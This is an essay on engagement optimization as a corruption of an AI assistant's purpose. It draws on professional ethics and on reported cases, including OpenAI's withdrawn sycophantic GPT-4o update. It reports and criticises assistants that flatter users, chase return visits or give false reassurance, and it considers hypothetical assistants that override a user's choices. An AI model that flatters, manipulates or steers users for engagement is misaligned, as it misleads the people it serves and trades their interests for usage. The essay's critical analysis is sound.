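# Engagement Optimization as the Corruption of an AI Assistant's Defining Good

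## What engagement optimization is and why it is called corruption

Engagement optimization is the practice of choosing a product's training signals, features or releases because they increase measured use, such as session length, the number of messages or the number of people who return the next day. Social media companies built their feeds this way, and since about 2023 developers of AI assistants have tracked many of the same numbers. Some critics call the result corruption because an assistant exists to help the person using it, and tuning it for return visits puts those visits ahead of that purpose.

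In April 2025, a user jokingly asked OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and it answered that the idea "has potential", as Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported for the New York Times in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Suppose someone asks the same question in earnest and is about to sign a lease. ChatGPT could answer frankly, questioning whether people would pay café prices for soggy cereal and suggesting a weekend stall first. Or it could flatter the user by calling the idea original and offering to draft the menu. The frank answer may leave the user deflated and away from the app for a while, whereas the flattering one brings them back every day that week to work on the menu, a logo and a launch party. If the developer scores answers by whether people come back, the flattering answer scores higher, even if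 nobody at the company intended flattery.

### How an assistant gets its behavior

A model first learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. This pre-training gives it fluency and a great deal of knowledge but no settled way of responding, so it could continue the café question in many ways. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the next steps. OpenAI fine-tunes the model on a broad set of ideal responses written by humans or existing models, then applies reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and an update makes the higher-scoring kind more likely and the lower-scoring kind less likely.

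According to OpenAI, several reward signals work at once, covering whether an answer is correct and helpful, whether it is safe, whether it fits the company's published description of how its models should behave, and whether users like it. The signals' relative weights shape the model's behavior. In the simplest scheme, the total reward is a weighted sum, R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …, where each r is a response's score on one signal and each w is that signal's weight.

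The weights given to helpfulness and user approval can determine which answer scores higher. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the frank café answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for approval, while the flattering one scores 0.4 and 0.9. With weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on approval, the frank answer scores higher, 0.78 to 0.50. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.54, as it does whenever approval carries more than about 45% of the weight. Flattery can therefore win without anyone writing a rule in its favor or any single signal being bad.

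Before deciding whether to release a trained model, OpenAI's staff run it through standard tests of ability and safety, and experienced colleagues spend time talking to it, which the company calls a "vibe check". A small number of users then get the new version in an A/B test, which compares their behavior with that of users on the old one. The company looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between two answers side by side, and patterns of use. It then has to weigh all these results and decide. It faces this decision often, having made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year.

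### What developers count

Engagement is a set of measures of how much people use a product. The most common is the number of active users, meaning how many different people use the product at least once in a day, week or month. Others include the time people spend on it and the share of users who come back.

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) defines three measures of engagement on Chai, a companion app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. Mean conversation length is the average number of messages a user sends per session. Day-30 retention is the fraction of users who talk to the chatbot on the thirtieth day after their first conversation. The retry rate is the fraction of responses that users asked the system to write again. Irvine and colleagues note that companies usually most want to raise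 retention, but that it is slow and costly to measure because the same people have to stay on the same chatbot for the full thirty days. The team therefore used conversation length as a quick first screen and ran the longer test only on versions that beat the previous best.

Developers mostly check these counts against each other rather than against evidence that people got something out of the product. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), a later paper on Chai's chatbots, concedes that retention may not match what is really of interest, then proposes average time spent per visiting user as a better proxy. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), a paper from the image-sharing site Pinterest, reports that a measure called "successful sessions" rises and falls with weekly active users and with the number of days a person was active in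 the past fortnight. That is a sensible way to predict use, but none of these measures would show whether a café owner is solvent.

### Where the counts enter

Engagement optimization enters most directly through the reward signal. Irvine and colleagues labeled past chatbot responses by whether the user kept talking. In their simplest setting, a response counted as engaging if the user sent any message after it. That label would score an offer to draft the café's menu, once the user says yes, above a frank answer that ends the conversation. They trained a second model to predict the label, drawing on a collection of 50 million partial conversations. The chatbot then produced several candidate replies to each user message (four, in the first experiments), and the app delivered the one with the highest predicted chance of continuing the conversation. In A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new users,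 mean conversation length rose by up to 70% and retention by more than 30%.

The experiment shows that the method takes few resources and needs no human to judge quality. But the experiment is old, the model was small by today's standards, and the team held that the purpose of a chatbot for idle conversation is to engage and entertain. We therefore can't infer how strongly a general-purpose assistant would respond to the same treatment.

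General-purpose assistants tend to be optimized for engagement less directly. In *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a Wall Street Journal report, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) describe a contest inside OpenAI between mass popularity and long-range research. They found that GPT-4o owed much of its popularity to training on head-to-head choices between responses, which ChatGPT offered users millions of times a day. These choices showed which answer users preferred, not whether they would come back, but staff also followed the model's effect on daily active users on internal dashboards. One person who worked on the model called the increase a "wow" bump.

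Developers can also use engagement metrics to choose which finished version of a model to release and which product features to favor. In April 2025, OpenAI released the GPT-4o candidate whose testers were more likely to return daily, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people. In a December 2025 memo, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for more personalization, which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations and even mirror a user's tone. A developer might want this kind of memory because it helps users with long projects, or because it gives them a reason not to start over with a competitor.

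Finally, usage can be a target for the whole company. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that when he brought in an audience-measurement firm in early 2023, some colleagues did not see why it mattered whether people used ChatGPT. By October 2025, a memo to all staff set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. Such a goal does not specify how to reach it. At about the same time, Fidji Simo, who led OpenAI's products, was pressing for a faster and more reliable chatbot, which would raise daily use by making the product better.

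### Why a developer cares

ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in early November 2026, up from 1 billion, according to a company figure reported by the research firm Sacra. The available message count is from mid-2025, when ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users. They sent some 2.5 billion messages a day, over 70% of them unrelated to work, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. At that volume, a change in training that skewed one answer in a thousand would have affected about 2.5 million exchanges a day.

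Most of these people pay nothing. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) counted just over 50 million subscribers among more than 900 million weekly users, or roughly one in eighteen. Subscriptions give the developer a particular reason to care about retention. A subscriber on a flat monthly fee who writes twice as much brings in no more money and costs more to serve, so the developer needs that person to renew. OpenAI takes this as a sign that its interests align with its users', reasoning that people will want to keep paying for ChatGPT if it really helps them.

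Advertising makes each further conversation worth something, even when the user never pays, because an ad earns money only if somebody sees it. In January 2026 OpenAI announced ads below ChatGPT's answers for free users and those on an $8-a-month plan (Fortune, 2026). By early December the business was earning at a pace of $3 billion a year, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). That figure followed the Cyber Monday shopping spike, and the pace before the holidays was $2 billion. OpenAI had promised at the outset not to "optimize for time spent in ChatGPT", but a columnist at Advisor Perspectives (2026) thought that promise would be hard to keep.

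Investors give companies another reason to seek engagement, because they pay today for growth that has yet to happen. When OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion, it announced that people spent four times as much total time with ChatGPT as with the next largest AI app. Eight months earlier, it had told users that it cared less about time spent than about whether they had done what they came for. A company can consistently report time spent to investors and decline to train on it, but presenting that number as evidence of its worth gives it a reason to want more. By August 2026, OpenAI was under growing pressure to justify its valuation before an expected stock market listing, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its ad business has already hit $1B in annualized revenue* (2026).

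### The charge and the reply

Critics charge that an assistant optimized for engagement no longer does its job for the reason the job exists. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) defines an advanced assistant by its function, which is to plan and act on the user's behalf, in line with the user's expectations. If an assistant answers in whatever way brings users back, it serves them only when good service also has that effect. It may often give sound advice and still fail the person with the café, whom good service would not bring back. Critics call this corruption because it displaces the good that defines the role, as when a doctor prescribes for some reason other than the patient's health.

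The complaint against engagement optimization must be about what governs the assistant's answers, because there is nothing wrong with merely wanting users to return. Gabriel and colleagues hold that assistants must answer to the competing claims of users, developers and society, and a developer that can't pay for its computers can't help anyone.

The reply is that people return to things that help them. A mechanic with regular customers is probably a good mechanic. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI said that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back ...". It added that less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked. Usage data in OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) fit this view, since people use ChatGPT more often over time and for a wider range of tasks. One would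 expect this if the early tasks had gone well, but also if people had formed a habit.

To support the charge, critics would have to show that what helps users differs from what brings them back in many exchanges, and that in those cases the developer's training or release decisions favored bringing them back. Growth in use is not evidence of either. Schechner and colleagues offer more relevant evidence. They report that early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on user preferences improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, yet did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where visitors choose between two models' answers. So popularity can rise while measured ability stays about the same. But those tests did not cover everyday advice, and an answer can become clearer or kinder, and so more useful, without any gain in science.

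Useful things generally attract regular users, but defenders of engagement optimization must also show that a given change was useful to the people it brought back. One could follow the two groups in an A/B test for some months and check whether the group that returned more often also fared better with what they came for. If someone had asked for advice on opening a café, for example, one could check whether it opened and what the owner now thinks of the advice. In August 2025 OpenAI said it was improving how it measures long-term usefulness, beyond whether the user liked an answer in the moment.

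## Regulative ideals and the human goods that define roles

Critics who compare an AI assistant with a doctor assume that a role can have a purpose of its own, whatever the person in it hopes to gain. The best-known early argument for that assumption is in Book I of Plato's *Republic* (c. 375 BC), where Socrates asks whether a doctor "in the precise sense" is a money-maker or a healer of the sick.

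### Plato's doctor

Thrasymachus, a teacher of rhetoric, tells Socrates that justice is whatever benefits the stronger. Rulers make laws for their own advantage, he argues, and subjects act justly when they obey. Socrates objects that rulers sometimes mistakenly order things that harm themselves. Thrasymachus answers that a ruler, strictly speaking, never makes mistakes, just as a doctor isn't acting as a doctor when he gets a case wrong. Socrates then asks what a doctor is in this strict sense, and Thrasymachus concedes that he is a healer.

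The rest of the argument follows from that concession. People invented medicine because the body has defects that it can't repair by itself. Medicine, taken strictly, has no such defect and so no needs of its own. A doctor, as a doctor, therefore considers the good of the body. In the same way, a horseman considers the good of horses, and a ship's pilot considers the good of the sailors. Each of these experts also has authority over what he looks after. So rulers, as rulers, consider the good of the people they rule, which is the opposite of what Thrasymachus set out to show.

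Thrasymachus replies that shepherds fatten their sheep for their masters' benefit and their own, and that rulers think of their subjects in the same way. It is a good reply, because a shepherd does take care of the sheep until they are slaughtered, and someone who watched only the daily care couldn't tell whether the shepherd was doing it for the sheep's sake or for the meat.

Plato's Socrates answers by treating wage-earning as a separate craft. He distinguishes crafts by what they produce. Medicine produces health, navigation produces safety at sea, and wage-earning produces wages. Medicine doesn't become money-making because doctors get paid, just as navigation doesn't become medicine because a pilot's health improves at sea. Since builders, pilots and doctors all receive pay, it must come from a craft they all practice in addition to their own. A doctor who works for nothing still benefits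 the patient. Socrates concludes that people demand pay for practicing a craft because the craft itself benefits someone else.

Part of this argument holds up well. One can say what counts as success in medicine without mentioning the fee, and getting rich doesn't make a quack a better doctor. But Socrates had just claimed that every craft serves the good of its object and never that of the practitioner, whereas wage-earning serves the person who practices it. Either wage-earning is not a craft or the general claim is false, and if the claim is false, Thrasymachus can ask why ruling shouldn't be another exception. It seems better to call earning a living a purpose someone can have in practicing any craft, which keeps the difference between healing and earning.

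Another problem is that a skill can serve opposite ends. Earlier in Book I, Socrates gets Polemarchus to agree that the person best at guarding against disease is also best at causing it undetected. Medical knowledge alone can't establish that doctors should heal. The natural place to look for that purpose is the doctor's role, meaning what patients and everyone else count on a doctor to do with the knowledge.

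Even then, the "precise sense" only settles how we describe a doctor's acts. The same prescription can cure a patient and earn a fee. When the two purposes conflict and the doctor chooses the fee, Socrates can say that she has stopped acting as a doctor, but the patient still needed her to act as one. *On the fragility of medical virtue in a neoliberal context* (Mayes, Blakley and colleagues, 2016) recounts how ancient physicians tried to keep the purposes separate through etiquette. Galen, a physician in the Roman Empire, held that nobody who values wealth above virtue can pursue medicine's true ends. He claimed never to have asked for payment, though he took it when patients offered. Doctors came to accept an honorarium, which was in theory a token of honor rather than a price, although they could eventually sue for it.

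Mayes and colleagues also describe a modern case, Monash IVF, an Australian fertility company that floated on the stock exchange in 2014. Its code of conduct told directors, employees and doctors that their "primary responsibility is to the Company and its shareholders as a whole". A newspaper critic worried that some fertility clinics were favoring IVF over surgery, simpler drugs or lifestyle changes, though Mayes and colleagues noted that nobody had yet shown that such commercial interests harmed patients. The trouble with the code is that it ranks the patient's good below making money. The doctors' income can't itself be the problem, because they need one under any arrangement.

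### How an ideal governs conduct

Plato leaves open how the goal of healing can govern the conduct of a doctor who also wants to be paid and is usually thinking about neither. In *Virtue Ethics and Professional Roles* (2001), the philosophers Justin Oakley and Dean Cocking offer an account. They work in virtue ethics, the family of theories on which an act is right if a person of good character would do it in the circumstances. Critics complain that this standard is too vague to guide anyone, and that good people sometimes do wrong from good motives. Oakley and Cocking answer both complaints with the idea of a regulative ideal.

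Bloch (2003), in *A practical philosophy for doctors?*, quotes Oakley and Cocking's definition of a regulative ideal. A person has one after having "internalised a certain conception of correctness or excellence" deeply enough to adjust their motives and conduct to it, or at least to keep them from conflicting with it. Budai (2025), in *Gyakorlati okosság a jogászi praxisban*, a Hungarian study of practical wisdom among lawyers, lists some of the conceptions Oakley and Cocking have in mind, including moral principles, an idea of what friendship is, the conventions of a musical genre and the rules of a grammar.

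Grammar is probably the clearest example of an ideal that guides people who aren't thinking about it. A fluent speaker telling a friend about the train she missed doesn't consult the rule that verbs agree with their subjects. But if she says "the trains was late", she hears the mistake and corrects it.

Oakley and Cocking give the example of a man who has internalized a conception of what it is to be a good father. Suppose he reads to his daughter at bedtime because he enjoys the story, not in order to be a good father. His ideal still guides him, because he would stop if he noticed that he was reading on for his own pleasure while she struggled to stay awake.

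The ideal thus sets a condition on his motives. He may act from enjoyment, habit, pride or a wish for money, as long as doing so doesn't conflict with the ideal and he would change course if it did. Philosophers call this kind of condition counterfactual because it concerns what he would do in circumstances that may never arise.

Things would go badly if the ideal had to be a motive in every act. In a 1976 example from the philosopher Michael Stocker, a hospital patient discovers that a friend has visited him out of duty, and the visit loses most of its value. A surgeon who thought about the importance of health during a difficult suture would be thinking about the wrong thing. A doctor who took an extra shift for the money would fail to meet the ideal, and so very few doctors would count as good.

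The condition is still demanding. Imagine two doctors who have prescribed the same drug to the same kinds of patients for years, each collecting a bonus for it. The first would switch as soon as a cheaper drug proved better, and the second would not. Their records are identical until then, but health regulates only the first doctor's conduct. To find out what governs someone, we need cases in which the ideal and the other motive would lead to different actions. It also helps to know whether the person looks for such cases, since a doctor who avoids reading about the cheaper drug in order to keep the bonus has already fallen short of the ideal.

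Good intentions are only part of acting well. Oakley and Cocking hold that most virtues have a practical side, so an act must also be suited to achieving what the virtue aims at. A doctor who bleeds a feverish patient out of pure kindness still doesn't act well. Oakley and Cocking use this point to answer the objection that good people can do wrong.

Some ideals apply across a whole life, while others hold only within a friendship, a family or a profession. Practical wisdom, Aristotle's name for the ability to deliberate well about what to do, coordinates them. An ideal specific to a role can require things that a general one would not. On Oakley and Cocking's account, a doctor may be right to refuse to help a suffering patient die, although he may also be right, as a husband, to support his own dying wife if she asks for help to die. In their book's introduction, Oakley and Cocking say they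 aim to explain how roles can guide action in their own right and still be subject to broader values.

### What makes a role a good one

A person can live up to a bad ideal. A torturer may take pride in his work, correct himself when he is clumsy and refuse bribes to go easy. Oakley and Cocking therefore give a criterion for the role as well as for the person in it in their chapter *A virtue ethics approach to professional roles* (2001). A good role must belong to a good profession, and a good profession is committed to a key human good, one that plays a crucial part in a flourishing life. The role must also contribute to the profession's goal. Torture serves no such good, so a torturer doesn't act any better by becoming more skillful.

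A role can also fail inside a respectable profession. For example, a mining company might employ a doctor to certify injured workers as fit to go back underground. Medicine serves health, but this job works against it, and a doctor who is quick and persuasive at it does more damage. On this account, an occupation is a profession because of the importance of the good it serves, not because it requires a license or an exam. Oakley and Cocking think this importance also makes failing in a professional role morally more serious than failing in another line of work.

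Health is the good that defines a doctor's role. Suppose a man with a cold asks for antibiotics, which do nothing against viruses. Writing the prescription would please him, end the appointment early and perhaps bring him back next winter. A doctor guided by the ideal of health explains why she won't, and tells him which symptoms would change her mind. She doesn't need to be consciously thinking about health to do this. Bloch lists compassion, truthfulness and courage among the traits that Oakley and Cocking want in a doctor, and this doctor needs all three to refuse the patient well. They count as a doctor's virtues because they help her serve health.

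The good that lawyers serve is justice. Their case is harder because they do things for clients that would look bad anywhere else. Oakley and Cocking accept that a vice in ordinary life can be a virtue in a role. They also don't think a lawyer may abandon a zealous defense merely because it troubles her conscience. In one example that Budai takes from the book, a lawyer defends a mobster. By fighting hard for him, she forces the prosecution to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, which gives the presumption of innocence its force. So she serves justice even if she finds her client repellent.

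Another of their lawyers works for an insurance company that wants at all costs to avoid paying an accident victim. If she drags out the claim, or makes it too expensive for the victim to pursue, she shows the same skill and loyalty to her client as the mobster's lawyer, but she uses them against the good that justifies having lawyers. Oakley and Cocking say that a "governing constraint" applies here, under which justice overrides the usual demands of a lawyer's role when those demands would make her party to grave injustice.

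Both of these lawyers may feel that they can do the job only by keeping a mental distance from the client. Oakley and Cocking treat this as a reason to ask whether the work is justified, though not as proof that it isn't. Detachment is acceptable if the role really serves the profession's goals, if the distance helps the lawyer perform it, and if the goals are sound all things considered. The mobster's lawyer meets all three conditions, but the insurance lawyer does not, and her discomfort may be how she first notices.

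### Goods inside and outside a practice

Alasdair MacIntyre had drawn a related distinction twenty years earlier, in *After Virtue* (1981). He imagines teaching chess to a bright seven-year-old who doesn't want to learn it but loves candy. The child gets 50 cents' worth of candy for playing once a week and another 50 cents' worth for winning, and the adult plays so that winning is difficult but possible. The child therefore plays to win. But as long as only the candy matters, the child has every reason to cheat whenever cheating will work. MacIntyre hopes that the child will eventually play for the particular kind of analytical skill, strategic imagination and competitive intensity that chess offers. Cheating would then be self-defeating, because the child would miss out on what he or she was playing for.

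The candy is an external good, since the child could get it in many other ways. For adults, the external goods are mainly money, status and power. A person can get a practice's internal goods only by taking part in it and accepting its standards. *Missing the point?*, a 2026 post on a University of Edinburgh blog, applies this distinction to students who use generative AI uncritically. They may still get the degree, but they miss the judgment and intellectual training that the work would have given them.

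MacIntyre does not object to external goods as such. In his example, candy is what first gets a child to play chess. His account fits Plato's doctor rather well, because the fee is external to medicine, and a doctor who cares only for the fee has no reason to do the work properly when nobody is looking.

MacIntyre differs from Oakley and Cocking over whose good defines the activity. The goods of chess belong largely to its players, whereas health belongs to the patient. A surgeon might love the intricacy of a certain operation and perform it skillfully on people who don't need it, without seeking money or fame. Oakley and Cocking can say at once that she fails as a doctor, because she isn't serving her patients' health. MacIntyre could reply that needless surgery is not excellent surgery, since the standards of the practice include the patient's recovery. That seems right, but it makes the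 patient's good the basis of the standards, which is where Oakley and Cocking begin.

The two accounts also draw their boundaries differently. Chess is clearly a practice for MacIntyre, but it wouldn't be a profession by Oakley and Cocking's criterion, since people can flourish without it. MacIntyre allowed that some practices might be evil, though he doubted that torture counted as a practice. To judge them, he had to add ideas about a whole human life and a shared tradition, whereas Oakley and Cocking make a human good part of what a good role is. MacIntyre is more useful on temptation, including how institutions can corrupt the practices they house, but Oakley and Cocking's account is more useful to a patient because it begins with what she came for.

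### Dare's defense of the standard conception

Before the book came out, Tim Dare had attacked an early version of its argument about lawyers. *Virtue Ethics and Legal Ethics* (Dare, 1998) defends what legal ethicists call the standard conception of the lawyer's role. On this view, lawyers should zealously advance their clients' aims within the law and stay morally neutral about those aims, and they bear no moral blame for the harm that lawful representation does to others. The legal system fixes these duties, and a lawyer's own character matters much less.

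Dare's argument starts from the purpose of law. People in a free society disagree deeply about how to live, and many of these disagreements will never end. But they can often agree on a fair procedure for reaching decisions, which even the losers have reason to accept. Lawyers give people access to that procedure. A lawyer who holds back because she dislikes a client's lawful aims replaces the public decision with her private judgment.

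He tests this on a case from a small New England town. An out-of-town developer bought the building that housed an artists' cooperative, a source of local pride. A lawyer new to the town did the legal work for a rent increase that drove the artists out. Older lawyers there thought a real professional would have restrained the client. Cocking and Oakley, in their early paper, likewise found that the lawyer had pursued the developer's claim without regard for other legitimate claims.

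Dare imagines a community in which some people believe that being a source of pride gives you a claim to your building, while others believe that the buyer owns it. After careful debate, they adopt a rule close to the second view, with notice periods to protect tenants. If lawyers who prefer the losing view then obstruct owners, they abuse their control over access to the law to reopen a dispute the community had settled.

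His other argument concerns the client. People go to professionals about things that matter greatly to them, such as their health or their home. They lack the expertise to do the work or to judge whether it was done carefully, and they usually don't know the professional personally. So they need to know in advance which values will guide the work. A profession can publish its rules but not its members' characters, so a client can't foresee when her lawyer will "have a fit of courage" and sacrifice her interests to some higher good.

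Oakley and Cocking can accept much of this. Their good lawyer follows an ideal of her profession rather than her private opinions, and in the 2001 book she overrides the usual demands of the role only to avoid grave injustice. Oakley has since moved further from the individual's character, arguing in *Developing a better targeted virtue ethics approach to medical regulation* (2025) that virtue ethics can evaluate medical policy directly. Budai also reports a reply by the Australian legal ethicist Reid Mortensen, who thinks that Dare confuses virtues with moral convictions. According to virtue ethics, lawyers should develop qualities such as sympathy and detachment, and Mortensen thinks a lawyer needs both even to carry out the standard conception.

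Mortensen's reply doesn't help the client who can't tell whether her lawyer has these qualities, but published rules leave her with much the same problem. If she can't judge how carefully the lawyer has worked, she often can't judge whether he has kept to the rules either. She depends on him to take the rules seriously in the part of the work that nobody checks. Dare asks lawyers to do this, and a lawyer who does it without constant reminders has something very like a regulative ideal.

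Dare later narrowed the duty of zeal as well, in a 2009 book that Budai discusses. Lawyers owe their clients "mere zeal", which means pursuing what the client has a legal right to, rather than "hyper-zeal", which means pursuing every advantage the law can yield. If a rich client can avoid paying a poor creditor because the time limit for the claim has run out, the lawyer may not waive that defense for him. But she also may not drag out a case or run up the other side's costs, even where the rules technically allow it, because a lawyer's role is to help people establish their rights and these tactics obstruct that.

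So Dare would also condemn the insurance lawyer, and for a similar reason, because she works against the purpose of her role. He and his opponents still disagree about the developer. Dare seems to have the better case there, since the law was reasonable, the tenants had some protection, and raising a rent is hard to describe as a grave injustice.

### Disputes over what a role is for

People disagree about the developer partly because "justice" can mean a fair outcome or a fair procedure. The lawyer served justice in the procedural sense, but she may have harmed it in the other sense by helping to break up the cooperative. An ideal with two meanings cannot guide a lawyer when those meanings conflict.

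Doctors and philosophers disagree about medicine's purpose too, even though health looks more definite. Olivieri (2018), in *Recta Ratio Agibilium in a medical context*, sets out the view of Edmund Pellegrino, a physician and philosopher who held that the purpose of medicine is the good of the patient. He divided that good into four parts. The most important is the patient's idea of the ultimate good in life. The others are the patient's capacity for reasoned choice, the patient's own view of what is best in the present situation, and the biomedical good. If a patient refuses a blood transfusion on religious grounds, a doctor who thinks of health as a working body will see only a loss, while one who follows Pellegrino has reason to respect the refusal.

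Olivieri adds that virtue ethics risks circularity, since it defines a good act as what a virtuous person would do and a virtuous person as one who does good acts. She thinks this risk remains even when the goal of the practice is clear, and, like Pellegrino, she wants moral principles alongside the virtues. Bloch, a psychiatrist, doubts that virtue ethics can resolve questions about euthanasia, involuntary hospitalization or the allocation of resources. He suspects that doctors will have to combine several theories.

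Oakley and Cocking have a partial answer to the charge of circularity. They derive a doctor's virtues from health, and we can usually tell whether someone's health has improved without first deciding who is virtuous. They have less of an answer to Bloch. A clinic might treat addiction by prescribing a substitute drug or by helping patients through withdrawal, and a doctor could defend either as serving health. In practice, hospitals and health services settle many such questions. Dare is right to the extent that institutions often have to specify what a role's good requires, even if they don't get to decide what that good is.

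This kind of disagreement matters less when judging clear failures. A doctor who orders a useless scan for the fee serves none of the four parts of the good in Pellegrino's account. A lawyer who exhausts an accident victim with delays serves neither a fair outcome nor a fair procedure. People can often recognize that another goal has displaced a role's good without a complete theory of the good.

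Welchman (2004), in *Review of the book Virtue Ethics and Professional Roles*, complains that Oakley and Cocking spend half the book criticizing utilitarians, who judge acts by their effects on well-being, and followers of Kant. She expects readers who want a professional ethics to find this too long, and readers who favor the rival theories to doubt that the problems are real. She still admired the book, and the bookseller Schweitzer Online quotes her as saying that the field has had few theoretical contributions "of this caliber".

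The readers Welchman has in mind can use regulative ideals without giving up their own theories. Oakley and Cocking accept that the principles of other moral theories can serve as regulative ideals. A utilitarian might hold that patients do better with doctors who regulate their conduct by the ideal of health than with doctors who work out the total consequences of every prescription. Oakley and Cocking argue at length that such a view gives a poor account of friendship, but a patient doesn't need to settle that argument to understand why her doctor prescribed a drug.

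## What an AI assistant is for

People can see that a doctor who orders a useless scan has failed because they have a rough idea of what doctors are for. They have had much less time to form an idea of what AI assistants are for, and the charge that engagement optimization corrupts an assistant depends on having one. If an assistant exists to give people whatever answer they like best at the moment, then the flattering reply about the soggy cereal café was a success.

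There are four main candidates for the assistant's defining good. It might be satisfying the preferences a user has now, or those she would have if she were better informed. It might be promoting her welfare, whether or not she wants what is good for her. Or it might be helping her with her own ends, honestly and with respect for her right to decide.

### A request for reassurance

Suppose a woman finds a lump in her breast four months before her daughter's wedding. She decides not to see a doctor until afterwards, and she asks an assistant to tell her that this is fine. Most breast lumps are harmless, and hers probably is too, but waiting is still a bad decision. Doctors want to see a new lump promptly because cancer is easier to treat when they catch it early.

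An assistant that serves the user's present preferences tells her what she asked to hear. It can truthfully say that most lumps are benign, and add that four months isn't long. She feels better and clicks the thumbs-up. The view that an assistant should serve present preferences is attractive because it makes the user the authority on her own life and spares the developer from needing a theory of what makes a life go well.

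But the developer has to work out what people prefer from what they choose, which involves a lot of guesswork. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the model of choice that AI researchers most often use:

P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)])

Here P(c) is the probability that a person chooses option c, E[U(c)] is its expected value to her, and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. When β is zero she chooses at random, and as β grows she gets closer to always choosing the best. Suppose β is 1, and people who see a comforting answer beside a frank one pick the comforting one nine times in ten. The formula then implies that the comforting answer is worth ln 9, or about 2.2 units, more to them, and a developer who trains on that estimate will get more comforting answers.

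The formula allows for mistakes, but only random ones. People who are frightened of a diagnosis tend to make the same mistake, which looks like a strong preference in the data. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that it is enough to learn people's biases along with their preferences, citing a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann. The same choices can fit both a sensible account of what someone wants and an absurd one in which she is trying to get what she wants least, and favoring the simpler account doesn't reliably pick out the sensible one. Designers of recommendation systems often make the bolder assumption that whatever a person is most likely to engage with is what she finds most rewarding.

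An assistant that serves informed preferences asks what the woman would want if she knew more. Perhaps she doesn't realize that a scan could settle the matter within weeks, or that she could go without telling the family. Once she knew, she would probably want the appointment, so the assistant tells her. This seems much better, and it still appeals only to what she wants. But she may hear all this and still say no. The assistant might reasonably conclude that fear is distorting her judgment and that a calmer version of her would go. If the calmer version's preferences are what count, it's hard to explain why the assistant shouldn't book the appointment.

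Making her welfare the assistant's purpose directly explains why false reassurance is bad for her, but it permits too much. An assistant with no other aim could exaggerate the danger, bring up the lump whenever she asked about flowers, or write to her daughter if it had access to her email. Any of these might get her to a clinic sooner. A doctor's concern for welfare is at least limited to health, but a general assistant hears about its user's diet, marriage, savings and religion, so it would have grounds to steer her in all of them.

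The remaining candidate starts from her aims: she wants to see her daughter married without worry spoiling the day, and presumably she wants to be alive afterwards. An assistant that helps with those aims tells her it can't say waiting is safe. It explains that the lump is most likely harmless, in which case an early appointment would let her stop worrying before the wedding, and it offers to help find a clinic. If she still prefers to wait, it tells her which changes should send her to a doctor sooner, and then resumes helping with the seating plan.

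I think most people would want this last assistant for themselves, and of the four it is the most like a good human assistant. It's also the least tidy, because it combines a good with two conditions on how to pursue it, and someone has to interpret her ends when they conflict.

### The ideal of a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reach a similar view by arguing against preferences as the target of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act reliably on human values. They accept learning from preferences in narrow tasks. Someone buying groceries or planning a trip usually knows how to weigh quality against cost, or time against comfort. A single score can represent those judgments well enough, and a system that uses it only for that task can do only limited damage.

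A general assistant works across many tasks over years, and its user's preferences change in that time. When they change through learning, informed preferences are a good guide. But a person may also take up an art form in order to come to appreciate it, or adopt a new way of life and care less about her career. She hasn't discovered a fact that her younger self missed, so neither set of preferences is better informed. People also adapt to their surroundings, including oppressive or addictive ones. After a year of late-night conversations, someone might prefer an assistant's company to her friends' while fully aware of what she has given up.

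An assistant that aims at whatever its user wants can succeed by changing what she wants. Adding up the preferences of her past, present and future selves doesn't help much, since somebody has to decide how much each self counts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences can't determine which preferences an assistant should serve. They propose aligning it instead with "the normative ideal of an assistant", a standard for good assistance. The assistant still has to learn what each user prefers, but the standard determines how it uses that knowledge.

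They add that developers already do something like this without describing it that way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the people who compare a model's responses are usually judging which is more helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than which they would enjoy more as customers, so their verdicts are evidence about a standard. This is accurate for paid raters working from instructions, but less so when a developer trains on the choices of ordinary users, because nobody has asked them to apply a standard.

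Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest four marks of a good assistant:

- It doesn't presume certainty about what a person wants, and it is careful about carrying a preference from one context into another. The woman may like blunt criticism of her wedding speech and still need a gentler manner when she asks about the lump.
- It recognizes that some choices are hard and that some options may not be comparable. It helps the person make an informed choice without pretending to know which option is best or trying to optimize her life.
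- It understands and respects her values, which can take priority over an immediate request. It leaves those values room to change through reflection and exploration, and doesn't manipulate them.
- It respects other people. It might try to talk an angry user out of hurting someone, and it might refuse to take part.

An assistant that is agnostic about hard choices shouldn't extend that agnosticism to easy ones. Whether to have a risky operation that might add a year of life could be a hard choice in their sense, but whether to get a new lump checked is not. An assistant would mislead the user if it presented the cases for and against checking the lump as equal.

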